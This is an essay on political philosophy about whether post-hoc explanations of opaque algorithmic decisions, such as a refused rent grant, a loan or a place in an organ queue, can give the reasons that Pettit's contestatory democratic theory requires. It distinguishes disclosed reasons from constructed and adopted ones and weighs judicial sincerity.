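# Whether post-hoc explanations of algorithmic decisions can meet the demand for justification

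## What is a post-hoc explanation, and how does it differ from a justification?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes or largely determines. Banks use such models to approve or refuse loans, and public agencies use them to allocate scarce benefits and score families' risk of child neglect. The person whom the decision concerns, called the decision subject, may want to know why it went against her. Many models are too complicated for anyone to find the reason by inspecting them, so organisations turn to a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output generated afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself.

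Contestatory democratic theory, developed mainly by Philip Pettit, holds that those who exercise power must give reasons that the people subject to it can challenge. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether a post-hoc explanation can supply such reasons. Part of the difficulty is that someone who asks "why?" may want to know how a decision came about or how it can be defended.

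### From a record to a decision

Older benefits software, such as Florida's ACCESS platform, applies rules that programmers wrote by hand. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such programs hand-coded systems. A learned model is instead a formula whose settings come from past cases. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank. The developers start with records of earlier borrowers, which list features such as income, employment, existing debt and credit history, and whether each borrower repaid. A training procedure adjusts the formula until its outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The formula then takes a new applicant's features and returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that she will default. The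 bank still has to turn this score into a decision, typically by setting a threshold and rejecting everyone whose score exceeds it.

*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of this sort for rental assistance in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, developed with the county's human services department. For every tenant with a recent eviction case, the system computes about 7,000 features from county and state records, including the number of past evictions, the rent owed, changes of address and visits to mental-health services. It then estimates how likely the tenant is to turn to homelessness services within twelve months, and the hundred tenants ranked highest become the candidates for help. About 20 per cent of the hundred tenants ranked highest by the best models turned to those services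 within a year, compared with about 2 per cent of all the tenants in the group.

The cut-off of one hundred is the number of people the county can help in a month and has nothing to do with the tenants themselves. The tenant ranked 101st misses out because of the budget as well as her score, and studying her file would not reveal the budget. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention* reports that the researchers designed the ranking to inform social workers, not to replace them, and that the county has piloted the model. Even when a person signs off on a ranking, it can still largely determine who gets the money.

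### Opaque models and readable ones

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (2016), traces opacity to deliberate secrecy by companies or states, to technical illiteracy, and to the character and scale of machine learning itself. Publication would address the secrecy and education would address the illiteracy, but neither helps when even a model's developers cannot understand how it works. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, describes how a model becomes this hard to understand. A large model can weigh billions of relations among a great many variables at once, and its output need not change smoothly, or always in the same direction, as an input changes. For example, a little more debt might raise one applicant's score sharply and leave another's unchanged.

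COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is opaque only because the company keeps its calculation secret. Rudin (2018) observes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the tool's documentation suggests people could follow the calculation if the company published it. Even if the owner of a deep neural network published every number in it, experts would still struggle to trace a single output to its grounds. A model is opaque in the strict sense when even experts with full access to it struggle in this way.

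Rudin compares COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input, with a three-rule model that an algorithm learned from Florida data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for a man aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. The two models were about equally accurate on data from Broward County. A 22-year-old with two earlier offences can find the rule that produced the prediction about him.

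An opaque model contains no such line, so the explanation has to come from somewhere else. Often a second, simpler model imitates the first on cases close to the one being explained, and the simpler model's terms serve as the explanation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes nearly the same distinction, between how a model functions and how it behaved. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that post-hoc methods are only approximate, so their results may not reflect how the model reached its output.

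A post-hoc explanation can be inaccurate because a different procedure from the model, with its own simplifications, generates it. The timing alone does no harm, since someone who consults the three rules a week after the prediction still learns its actual basis. A post-hoc explanation may match the model's workings closely or hardly at all, and the person subject to the decision cannot tell which from the wording.

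Readability is a matter of degree, though. Lipton remarks that an unwieldy rule list, or a linear formula with enough terms, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. One of the two best models in the Allegheny project was a logistic regression, a standard example of a readable model. Logistic regression is essentially a weighted sum, but nobody can hold a weighted sum of close to 7,000 features in mind.

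The usual argument for accepting opaque models is that they are more accurate, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for a readable one, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), which used health-survey answers, a readable model scored 0.843 and the best opaque one 0.844. In Allegheny, the logistic regression tied with a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, the real advantage of opaque models is with images and free text. They regard approximate post-hoc explanation as a technical necessity once a model is too complex to inspect. For the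 tables of facts that a housing office keeps, the advantage looks small, and an office that picks an opaque model will often have had a readable alternative.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Even a perfect account of how a model works would not establish whether its decisions are justified. Rudin's three rules, for example, predict an arrest for an 18-year-old man with a clean record but not for an 18-year-old woman with the same record. A reader can tell from the rules that the predictions differ because of sex, but not whether a court may take sex into account.

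Tajouri and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which reports how a decision came about, from a justification, which offers reasons for finding it acceptable. A loan applicant who learns that her income fell below the bank's threshold has an explanation, but she may reply that the threshold is absurd. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to defend the threshold by some standard, for instance by showing that it keeps people from taking on debts they could not repay. That defence might fail even if the explanation was true.

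One can also justify a decision while knowing little about how it was made. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a policy of treating the sickest patients first in a flu outbreak. An auditor can check afterwards whether the patients who received treatment were the sickest. The auditor can also ask whether the policy has left Black patients without treatment more often than white patients and, if so, whether it still deserves support. The auditor can do both without examining the inner workings of the system that ranked the patients.

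### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers of action draw this distinction more exactly. They call the consideration that moved someone to act a motivating reason. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" the action, whether or not it moved anyone.

Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with John, who believes he may have caught a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood for the first time because he knows the transfusion service will test it and notify him if he is infected. His wish to find out is his motivating reason. It explains why he donated but does not justify donating, because the normative reasons on balance favour going to his doctor. John knows his doctor could test him without putting other people at risk, but he cannot be bothered to go.

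John had a clear motive but a poor justification. An action can also have a good justification that did not motivate it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But some members of the government own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and that is why they acted. A press release about obesity would then give a good reason for the tax but a false account of why the government introduced it.

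Jonathan Dancy, whom the encyclopedia entry quotes, warns against thinking that there are two kinds of reason here. We can ask what moved the agent and whether it was a good reason to act, and the same consideration can answer both questions. For example, a government that taxed the drinks to reduce obesity could cite obesity in answer to either question.

A model has no motives, so the term "motivating reason" applies to it only loosely. The closest equivalent is whatever in the input actually produced the score through the formula. Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are meant to provide such reasons but don't, and that decision subjects should want normative reasons anyway. Anyone who cares about the actual grounds for a decision will resist that second conclusion.

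### A refused rent grant

In a fictional case, a tenant applies to her city for an emergency rent grant, and the city's opaque model rejects her application. Her file records that she is at least two months behind on rent and that she moved within the past year. The refusal letter gives one of these facts as the reason. A separate program selected that fact after the model had computed the score.

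Rent arrears seem like a reason to help a tenant, so a city that cites them when refusing help needs to defend its decision. A city with a small fund might argue that a single grant seldom saves a tenancy already months behind. Officials in Allegheny County similarly told Data-Smart City Solutions that people at very high risk likely need more than financial assistance. A city might also prefer to spend its money on settled tenancies rather than recent ones. Whichever fact the letter cites, a caseworker could probably give a respectable normative reason based on it.

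The caseworker could do so without knowing anything about the model. The score may have depended on the fact in the letter, the other fact, or the two in combination, and the tenant can't tell which. Her city resembles the government with its press release, except that nobody has to be lying, because the officials who sent the letter may know as little as she does about where the score came from. For Lazar, explaining something means bringing an audience to a justified understanding of it, not just a feeling of understanding. The letter could easily make the tenant feel that she understands the decision without giving her a justified understanding of it.

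The explanation may be intelligible and reasonable yet contain nothing true about why the city refused her. Does it still give her what the city owes her?

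## What does contestatory democratic theory demand of a decision-maker?

What the city owes the tenant depends on why people with power owe anyone reasons. Pettit's answer starts from a theory of freedom, in which a person is free when nobody dominates her, and others dominate her when they can interfere in her choices as they please, even if they never do. Pettit (2019), in *The General Will, the Common Good, and a Democracy of Standards*, gives the example of a kindly master who lets a slave do much as he likes. In Pettit's view, the slave is still unfree because he depends on the master staying kind. Axtmann (2019), in *Freedom and political form*, contrasts this view with Jeremy Bentham's definition of liberty as the absence of restraint, under which the slave is free as long as the master leaves him alone.

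Freedom in Pettit's sense needs legal protection. The law must deter interference enough that people have no reason to fear their neighbours or defer to them, though it doesn't have to make interference impossible. But the state that provides this protection also taxes, coerces and punishes, so it may itself come to dominate people. Pettit quotes the eighteenth-century mathematician Richard Price, who wrote that people under a master's power are not free "however equitably and kindly they may be treated". Price said the same of whole communities, with Britain's American colonies in mind. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) therefore denies that a state can earn legitimacy through the benefits it delivers or the skill and virtue of its officials. Citizens must also share equally in controlling what it does.

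The city therefore cannot satisfy the tenant merely by showing that its model is accurate, since even a despot could provide that benefit. The demand for reasons in Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001) covers the decisions of every arm of government, including the bureaucracy. It would therefore apply to a refused grant even if the refusal is not interference, Pettit's examples of which are laws, taxes and penalties. He extends the demand to workplaces, community organisations and families, where someone who cannot contest a decision has little protection except to leave. The tenant can apply to only one city, unlike a rejected borrower, who can try another bank.

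### Citizens as editors

Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, proposes that the purpose of democracy is to make government follow public reasons, rather than to let a people assert its collective will, as is usually thought. Public reasons are the considerations that people who debate policy come to accept as relevant and expect one another to accept. They include the general prosperity, the efficient pursuit of agreed ends, and complaints that others recognise as reasonable, such as that a measure will make life hard for the poor. A policy's advantage to the speaker's own group is not by itself a public reason.

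A government may overlook a policy that public reasons support, which Pettit calls a false negative. Elections guard against this, because candidates who compete for votes have an incentive to find such policies and to carry them out if they want to win again. A government may also adopt a policy that public reasons do not support, which he calls a false positive. Elections are a weaker defence against this, because a majority may vote for its own interests, and insiders may work theirs into the way policy is carried out. The designers of a housing model are such insiders. The council may have voted for a rent fund, but whoever chose the model's features and its cut-off largely decided who gets the money.

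Pettit relies on contestation to guard against false positives. He compares citizens to the editors of a newspaper and their elected representatives to its authors. Editors have interventional control when they reject or amend an article. They have inhibitory control when an author censors herself because she expects their objections. They have virtual control over every article they let through, because they could have stopped it and so share responsibility for it. Only interventional control involves causing a change, while the other kinds exist because the newspaper would have come out differently if the editors had thought differently.

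Applicants for rent grants have interventional control if an appeal can reverse a refusal, and inhibitory control if officials drop a dubious feature from the model because they expect complaints. Virtual control is the easiest kind to claim on the public's behalf, because nobody has to do anything. It is also the easiest to lose to opacity, because people who cannot understand a decision do not control it by letting it stand, just as an editor who cannot read an article does not control it by letting it through.

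### Something to contest

A right to object is of little use when a decision has no grounds to dispute. Suppose the council had divided the rent fund among neighbourhoods by haggling, and the tenant's neighbourhood had weak representatives. If she asked why she got nothing, the honest reply would be that other people had more votes. She could not show that reply to be unsound or irrelevant, because nobody had offered it as a reason for the decision. Pettit argues that where bargaining or "naked, unargued preference" settles a matter, there are no grounds for a challenge, and people receive the decision as a dictate. A court's judgment is different, because the judge must state grounds, which the losing side can examine for flaws. If the city gave the tenant only her score, she would be closer to the tenant who lost out through haggling than to the losing side in court, because she could check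 the arithmetic but do little else.

Pettit says that to challenge majorities and officials, citizens must be able to ask for the reasons that support a decision and to dispute whether those reasons are relevant, whether they are sound, and how far they support the decision. Citizens must also be able to expect a fair hearing and an impartial ruling that takes effect against the government where necessary. Designated representatives can bring the challenge on their behalf.

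All of this presupposes that people share a set of considerations that count, and that each part of government is committed to justifying its decisions by the ones relevant to its work. A housing office, for example, might have to justify its decisions by need and by the chance that a grant will save a tenancy, and could not use a reason that would only support building a road.

The reasons a body gives must also affect what it does. Pettit calls an agent conversable when others can reason with it to some effect. Such an agent must be "disposed to act as the reasons require or, at the least, to adjust" when critics show that its reasons were inappropriate or did not support what it did. People can take its words at face value and hold it to them later. In Pettit's example, a workforce fails this test when it votes against paying for a safety measure even though each premise in favour of it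 has majority support. He wants the group as a whole to be conversable because it outlasts its members and often has too many of them for anyone to question individually. Similarly, the tenant needs an answer that binds the housing office, whichever caseworker signed the letter.

### Five conditions

These passages yield five conditions for a decision-maker to meet. Pettit does not present them as a list, and the names and order are not his.

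The relevance condition requires reasons that the community accepts as bearing on decisions of that kind. An official who refused the tenant because her landlord was a friend of the mayor would breach it. The support condition requires that the reasons favour the decision. Rent arrears are relevant to a rent grant, but they fail this condition unless the city can show why they count against the tenant. A false statement also fails it, even if the statement would be relevant if true. If the tenant had cleared her arrears in March, the city could not justify a refusal in April by saying that she was in arrears.

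The guidance condition requires that the stated reasons guided the decision. If the letter cites her arrears but the model lowered her score because of her recent move, the letter fails this condition, even if the city can defend arrears as a reason.

The answerability condition requires the decision-maker to change its decision or its later conduct when someone shows that the stated reasons fail. If the tenant proves that she has paid what she owed, the office must reopen her case rather than keep the refusal in place and look for another reason.

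The fair-hearing condition requires an impartial body to judge the challenge. Pettit says that courts, tribunals and ombudsmen must be separate from the people whose decisions they review, since otherwise challengers would have no confidence in the result. An office that readily corrects its mistakes but judges every complaint itself is answerable but does not offer a fair hearing. If an independent tribunal finds for the tenant and the office ignores the ruling, the tenant has had a fair hearing but the office is not answerable.

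### Guided by reasons, or answerable for them

Pettit's wording leaves some doubt about whether a decision-maker must meet the guidance condition, but several passages suggest that it must. In the 2001 paper he wants groups to make their judgments in a way that "answers to reasons alone". He also says that people who deliberate should be "guided by right reasons", meaning sound reasons that support the conclusion, and that someone who reaches a correct conclusion for the wrong reasons does not understand why it is correct. In the 2004 paper he says the purpose of democracy is to get public reasons to guide government. On this strict reading, the city has failed the tenant if its model based its decision on her move but its letter cited her arrears, even if the arrears would be a good reason.

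The words "at the least" support a weaker reading. They imply that an agent can fail to act as its reasons require and still be conversable, provided it adjusts when critics point out the failure. Pettit also describes citizens as challenging the reasons "quoted" and the grounds "adduced", and these words fit any reason an official gives in defence of a decision, whether or not she made the decision for that reason. Even the 2004 paper in places requires only that policies be "justifiable" by public reasons, directly or through the procedure that produced them, and a policy can meet that requirement whatever its makers were thinking.

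Pettit's text better supports the weaker reading as an account of the minimum, because "at the least" comes in the sentence where he says what contestation needs from an agent. Of the strict passages, the remark about right reasons belongs to a separate argument about whether majority voting helps a group find the truth, and he presents it there as an assumption that deliberative democrats share. The line about answering to reasons alone is part of his case for contestation, but it is an additional argument for preferring one voting procedure to another. The strict reading better describes what he expects in the ordinary case, where an agent's decisions track its reasons and nobody has to correct it.

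Answerability is still a demanding condition. If the city's letter to one tenant says she was refused because she is two months behind, and the city then pays another tenant who is also two months behind, the first can cite her letter to challenge the office. A reason that played no part in the first tenant's score will be a poor predictor of the second's. An office that gives such reasons will therefore keep contradicting itself unless its staff override the model to match their letters. That would make the office answerable, but the reasons in the letters would then guide its later decisions.

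### Who judges the challenge?

Critics think Pettit gives too much power to the courts and experts who would conduct a fair hearing. Axtmann argues that his theory leaves the people no role as a force that could transform the political order. He traces this to the republican tradition on which Pettit draws. Cicero feared the multitude, and James Madison favoured a large republic partly because majorities would find it harder to combine there. Axtmann thinks Pettit inherits their aim of curbing democracy. The charge has some substance, since Pettit ends the 2004 paper with the slogan "No democratization without depoliticization" and wants appointed commissions to set guidelines for criminal sentencing and for whether and how to legalise prostitution.

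Pettit replies that politicians seeking re-election are often badly placed to apply public reasons. His best-known example is the 1988 American presidential election, in which George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a terrible crime by a prisoner on furlough from that state. The state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere, but politicians in many countries learned never to look soft on crime. A commission could weigh the costs and benefits of sentencing policy more calmly, while parliament kept ultimate control at arm's length. Pettit concedes that this arrangement would be undemocratic if democracy meant the rule of a collective will, but denies that it is undemocratic if democracy means the rule of public reasons. Pettit (2024) adds that citizens who control the constitution through its amendment procedures have some derived control over the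 arrangements it imposes.

The reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who, like Axtmann, objects to the definition of democracy behind it. It also depends on experts having to give reasons that outsiders can assess. Pettit expects an electoral commission to face a public outcry if it cannot justify its boundaries by guidelines that all parties have accepted. That safeguard works less well when the experts rely on an opaque model. Pamuk warns in *Beyond Transparency* that the public needs specialists to interpret the technical details that agencies disclose about their models, and that these specialists often come from the companies that built the tools. The specialists gain influence over both officials and citizens, and the existing ways of holding public servants to account do not cover them.

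### Other grounds for the demand

One can reject Pettit's theory of freedom and still think that the city owes the tenant reasons. Binns (2017) notes in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that people disagree about what makes a justification adequate. A bank that has refused a loan might point to the past success of its learning method, the scientific rigour of its psychometric test or even divine providence, and the applicant might believe in none of them. Accountability would be a formality if the bank's standards always prevailed, but if the applicant's did, a person with unusual standards could object to even the most accurate and responsible system. Binns argues that the bank must instead defend its system by standards of knowledge and morality that all reasonable people could accept. The same test rules out some complaints by decision subjects. For example, a tenant whom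 landlords used to favour for his religion has no grievance when a fairer model removes that advantage.

Binns's account depends mostly on relevance and support. It also requires answerability, because a decision-maker whose justification fails may have to revise the decision or face a sanction. He says little about who would conduct a hearing, and he does not insist on guidance for each decision. He suggests that a justification might fail by default if the bank could say only that a neural network produced the result. But he thinks knowing what goals a system serves can matter more than knowing how it arrived at a particular output.

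Pamuk objects that a standard beyond political dispute turns citizens into passive recipients of justifications. Pamuk places Binns in a tradition associated with John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, in which power is legitimate when its justification would be acceptable to every citizen. No justification would satisfy all actual citizens, so these theorists imagine better-informed and better-motivated ones. Pamuk prefers to treat justification as a political practice in which officials defend their decisions in public, perhaps by appealing to partisan values, their opponents question them, and institutions can impose sanctions. On this view, that process determines whether a justification is good enough.

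Pamuk's example of a government escaping the process is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. Officials first cited a 1952 immigration statute, later mentioned only a criminal-records check, and showed the students no evidence. Nobody can hold a department to its reasons when the reasons change and the evidence stays hidden, so a theory like Pamuk's requires answerability and a fair hearing above all. It is less strict than Pettit's about which reasons are relevant. Pettit admits only reasons that all sides accept, though he too looks for them in actual debate rather than in what ideal citizens would accept. Guidance matters less to Pamuk, who is more concerned that officials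 defend how they design and use a system than that they defend its individual outputs.

Other democratic theories require that reasons guide the decision. Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals and that people must be able to see that they do. For offices that carry out the law, this would mean basing decisions on reasons that connect the facts of a case to what the legislature decided, and giving the people affected access to those reasons. A judge who convicted a guilty man by tossing a coin would violate this requirement, even if she wrote an excellent judgment afterwards. A risk score is also hard to reconcile with the requirement, because the score depends on how other people with similar records behaved. The requirement might be easier to meet for the city's decision to adopt the model, if the city gave public reasons for that decision and kept automated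 systems out of its appeals.

Lazar reaches a similar position without relying on non-domination. He asks what those in power do, how they do it, and whether they have the right to do it, and he argues that a good justification of a decision answers only the first question. Citizens must also be able to find out whether officials are following proper procedures and acting within their authority. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people on benefits, and an explanation of its decisions showed that it averaged people's incomes under a rule it should not have applied. A defence of collecting overpaid benefits would not have revealed this. Lazar therefore wants the powerful to make "the right decision for the right reasons", which closely matches the guidance condition. He also wants there to be ways to contest decisions and hold officials to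 account.

Lazar differs from Pettit over who can demand the explanation. He thinks that officials owe it mainly to the political community, and that they need not explain every decision as long as they could if asked. A tenant whom the city had good reason to refuse may have no valid complaint, but her fellow residents may still have one, because the city acts in their name. Lazar compares a community in their position to a person who bases every decision on an astrologer's pronouncements and happens to choose well. She is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

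## Must the stated reasons be the ones that produced the decision?

Lazar's astrology example suggests that something is wrong when a decision turns out well for reasons nobody understands. Many philosophers and lawyers disagree. They think that people with power owe good reasons for what they do, and that it matters little whether they acted on those reasons. In their view, the guidance condition, which requires that the stated reasons guided the decision, is too strict.

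### Disclosed, constructed and adopted reasons

Some reasons given after a decision are more suspect than others. Suppose a caseworker refuses a tenant a grant on Monday because the tenant is two months behind on rent, and explains this in a letter on Friday. The caseworker is disclosing a reason that guided the decision all along.

Now suppose she refused the grant on Monday because the model's score was low, without knowing why it was low. On Friday she looks through the file for something that would support a refusal, and finds the arrears. The reason she has constructed may be excellent, but it played no part in her decision.

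A housing panel might then adopt the reason she found. It decides that two months of arrears are enough to refuse a grant, and resolves to treat other tenants the same way and to reverse this refusal if the record of arrears turns out to be wrong. This doesn't change what happened on Monday, but the refusal depends on the arrears from Friday onwards.

A post-hoc explanation discloses a reason if it correctly identifies what lowered the score, and otherwise constructs one. An explanation program cannot adopt a reason, because only people with authority over the decision can do that. The guidance condition clearly allows disclosed reasons and excludes constructed ones. It is less clear whether it allows adopted reasons, since they guide the city's later actions but did not guide its original decision.

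### The case for good reasons alone

Babic and colleagues think normative reasons are enough to justify a decision, so they see no problem in principle with a justification that someone works out afterwards.

Babic and colleagues take appeal courts as their model. An American federal appeal court usually accepts the facts as the trial judge found them, and asks whether she made legal errors and whether her stated reasons are sound. The appeal judges may suspect that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor, but they review the opinion she wrote. The same holds when a judge interprets a statute. Suppose she must rule on whether wetlands count as "navigable waters" under the US Clean Water Act. Her reading is persuasive if it is supported by evidence, such as whether wetlands generally connect to rivers and what the drafters intended, regardless of how much she cares about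 wetlands. Babic and colleagues add that a judge's real motives may be hidden even from her.

They apply this to Tom, a patient whom an automated system has placed low in a queue for kidneys. They argue that an explanation program would give Tom neither the system's real grounds nor a moral reason for his place. To justify his place, someone would have to compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant, his ability to cope with surgery and his expected years of life with those of the other patients. The comparison would also have to respect moral limits, such as a rule against considering race or religion.

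This proposal has an advantage. Kidneys are scarce, so Tom presumably wants to know whether the people ahead of him have better claims. Even a perfect account of the computation would not tell him that, but the people who run the queue could, without understanding the model. They therefore cannot use the model's opacity as an excuse.

### The bribed judge

If only the quality of the stated reasons mattered, a judge who took a bribe and then wrote a flawless opinion would have given the loser everything he was owed. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal, but they regard such cases as extreme exceptions.

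The exception can be explained without giving up their view. An appeal court relies on the trial judge's findings about which witnesses to believe, and a bribe removes the reason to rely on them. But suppose her findings were correct because the party who bribed her had the better case anyway. The loser would still want a new trial before an honest judge, and it is hard to see why he should be denied one.

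Another of their examples supports the same conclusion. They imagine a transparent algorithm that allocates organs by accepted factors, except that patients who drive a red sports car are slightly less likely to get a fair allocation. They use it to show that people can understand an algorithm and still distrust it. But a patient with a red sports car might also have a legitimate medical reason for his low priority, and learning that reason would hardly restore his trust.

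The other example is a fuller version of Tom's queue. It has 100 patients. The first 50 places go to white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the last 50 go to Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. Tom, who is Black, is in 57th place. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this. They then suppose that a random draw settled every place, and allow that one could argue the outcome is justifiable despite its racial pattern. The queue is the same in both versions, so the defence depends on how the queue came about. Anyone who tells Tom that it was a lottery needs it to have been a lottery. (Tom would have grounds for doubt, since a fair draw would divide the patients in exactly this way about once in 10<sup>29</sup> attempts.)

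These cases support a narrower requirement than the guidance condition. They suggest that improper grounds must not have produced the decision, but leave open whether the stated reason must have produced it. Babic and colleagues can accept this requirement because they allow a justification to rest on the process, the outcomes or both. It can also be easier to check, since an investigator can prove a bribe from bank records without reconstructing everything the judge thought. But under this requirement, good reasons for an outcome are not always enough. Somebody must also learn enough about the process to rule out improper grounds, and a respectable fact picked from the file afterwards does not help to do that.

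### What good reasons can hide

People who defend the guidance condition worry that good reasons can be used to hide real motives. *Motive Matters*, an essay on liberalism and insincerity, considers a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people. Without the dislike, he would not oppose it, or not as strongly. Reasonable people disagree about affirmative action, so he can easily find a respectable argument for his position. His opponents could spend years answering that argument without addressing his motive. The essay distinguishes people who disagree because of good reasons from those who merely have good reasons available.

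A model can produce the same result with no dislike involved. Suppose the city's model had learned to give lower scores to tenants from one neighbourhood, most of whom belong to an ethnic minority. Many of them would be behind on their rent, as applicants to a rent fund often are. The city could cite arrears in every refusal letter, and each letter would be true and defensible on its own. But no tenant could tell from her letter that her neighbourhood had made the difference.

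Citing a reason that did not change the outcome also wastes the tenant's effort. For example, the city might give grants to applicants who score at least 0.50, and she might score 0.38. Without the arrears in her file she would have scored 0.41, and without the recent move, 0.57. If the city cites the arrears and she proves that she has paid, her corrected score is still too low, and the city can send another letter citing the move, which she must then dispute. If it had cited the move first, she could have won the grant by proving that she had not moved.

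Someone who thinks good reasons are enough could reply that the city should pay her once its argument about arrears is refuted, whatever her new score is. That would solve her problem, but only because the city would now be acting on the reason given in its letter. The arrears would then matter to the decision, even though they made little difference to the score.

### Must officials believe the reasons they give?

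Political philosophers have long debated similar questions about citizens and officials. Robert Audi, writing about religion in politics, proposed that people should not advocate coercive laws unless they have adequate secular reasons and are willing to offer them. His stricter second principle requires that those reasons also motivate them. A third possibility lies between the two, since a person can believe that a reason is good enough without being moved by it.

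Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, argues that judges must at least believe the reasons they give. Courts use the force of the state against people who often had no choice about being there, so judges need reasons sufficient to justify their decisions and must make those reasons public. People seem to want these reasons. Schwartzman quotes Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who reported that her appeal court promised an immediate decision to parties willing to do without a written opinion, and that nobody had accepted in her nearly five years there.

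Martin Golding, a legal philosopher whom Schwartzman quotes, thinks it unfortunate but irrelevant if a judge does not believe her own reasons, because whether a decision can be justified depends on how well reasoned it is. Schwartzman agrees that a judge may give a sufficient reason she does not believe, or sincerely give a bad one. But he thinks judges are more likely to give sufficient reasons if they offer only those they believe to be sufficient. He also argues that when judges hide the actual grounds of their decisions, nobody else can examine those grounds. Scholars and litigants can guess, but their guesses may be unrelated to the judge's actual reasons.

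The point about likelihood is fairly weak, since it would no longer hold if someone found an equally reliable way to produce reasons that nobody believed. The point about hidden grounds is stronger, and seems to require more than Schwartzman asks for. He imagines a judge on a three-judge court who thinks either of two grounds would be enough to decide a case. The judge prefers the ground that would extend the law, but his colleagues reject it, so he bases the court's opinion on the other. Schwartzman calls this sincere, and thinks the judge has no duty to mention the ground he prefers. Yet the judge may have reached his own decision on that ground, which the public cannot examine. The omission seems harmless mainly because the court's decision depends on the published ground. If someone refuted it, his two colleagues would have no reason left for the outcome.

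Sincerity alone would not protect the tenant. A caseworker who finds the arrears on Friday may believe that they justify a refusal, so her letter would be sincere even if the arrears had no effect on the score. The letter could still mislead the tenant, who will naturally assume that a true statement about her arrears in a refusal letter gives the reason for the refusal. Schwartzman retells a story in a footnote about St Athanasius, who also misled people with a true statement. He was rowing on a river when his persecutors approached in a boat and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and rowed on past them. If the city does not know what lowered the tenant's score, it would have to tell her so to avoid misleading her.

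Such an admission might satisfy some critics of strict rules about public reasons. *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* describes their argument that officials who honestly state their beliefs show no disrespect, even when other people cannot assess the reasons they offer, but the essay defends the rule that officials should offer accessible reasons. With an honest admission, the tenant would no longer be deceived, but she would still have nothing to contest.

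Some legal writers ask for even less. When the US Supreme Court upheld the duty to buy health insurance in 2012, some accounts suggested that Chief Justice John Roberts had voted out of concern for his own legacy and the Court's. Hageman argues in *Judicial candor and extralegal reasoning* that a judge with such motives needs a legal justification "and no more". Others fear that frankness would reduce public support for courts or produce many separate opinions. Schwartzman replies that they have little evidence for these effects, and that duties of truthfulness do not rest on good consequences alone.

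A more cynical response is that politicians routinely say one thing and do another. Krotoszynski (2022) answers that politicians have to win elections, whereas federal judges are appointed for life. He cites Ronald Dworkin's view that the legitimacy of a constitutional court's judgment depends on the quality and sincerity of its reasons. The officials who choose and run a housing model are like judges in that tenants cannot vote them out.

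### The uses of hypocrisy

Even insincere reasons can restrain the people who give them. Jon Elster, who studied the constitutional assemblies of late eighteenth-century Philadelphia and Paris, calls this the civilising force of hypocrisy. A delegate who wants something for his own group can't easily say so in public, so he looks for an argument that appeals to the common good. If the argument fits his interests too neatly, people will see through it, so he may have to give up part of what he wanted. He will also look like an opportunist if he abandons the argument when it no longer suits him. Pettit cites Elster among the theorists who expect public deliberation to screen out self-regarding concerns. Babic and colleagues similarly observe that although people can give false justifications, stating a justification exposes it to scrutiny.

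Frederick Schauer's article *Giving Reasons* (1995) explains how a stated reason commits the person who gives it. A reason is usually more general than the decision it supports. If an office refuses a tenant's application because she is two months behind on rent, it implies that being two months behind counts against other applicants too. The commitment is not absolute. The office may still pay another tenant with the same arrears because he has just found a job, but that reason is also general and applies to everyone in arrears who has just found a job. An official who gives a reason insincerely is as committed as one who means it, because the commitment comes from what the official said, not what they were thinking.

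Many post-hoc explanations don't commit the decision-maker to a general rule. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a bank refuses Steve a loan. An explanation program assigns weights to facts such as his income and debts, but would assign different weights for another applicant, Stacey. Likewise, "Your arrears lowered your score" implies nothing about the next tenant with arrears. It becomes a reason in Schauer's sense only when the office accepts arrears of that size as a ground for refusal.

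Babic and colleagues also see value in this sort of consistency. Later in their flu example, the doctors find that most of the patients they have treated are white, and switch from treating the sickest first to treating the poorest first. The treated group may end up racially balanced, but the process may still seem objectionable. Babic and colleagues think the doctors should at least disclose the switch and the reason for it, which might itself need justifying. Each policy could be defensible by itself, so the complaint must be about whether the doctors kept to what they had said.

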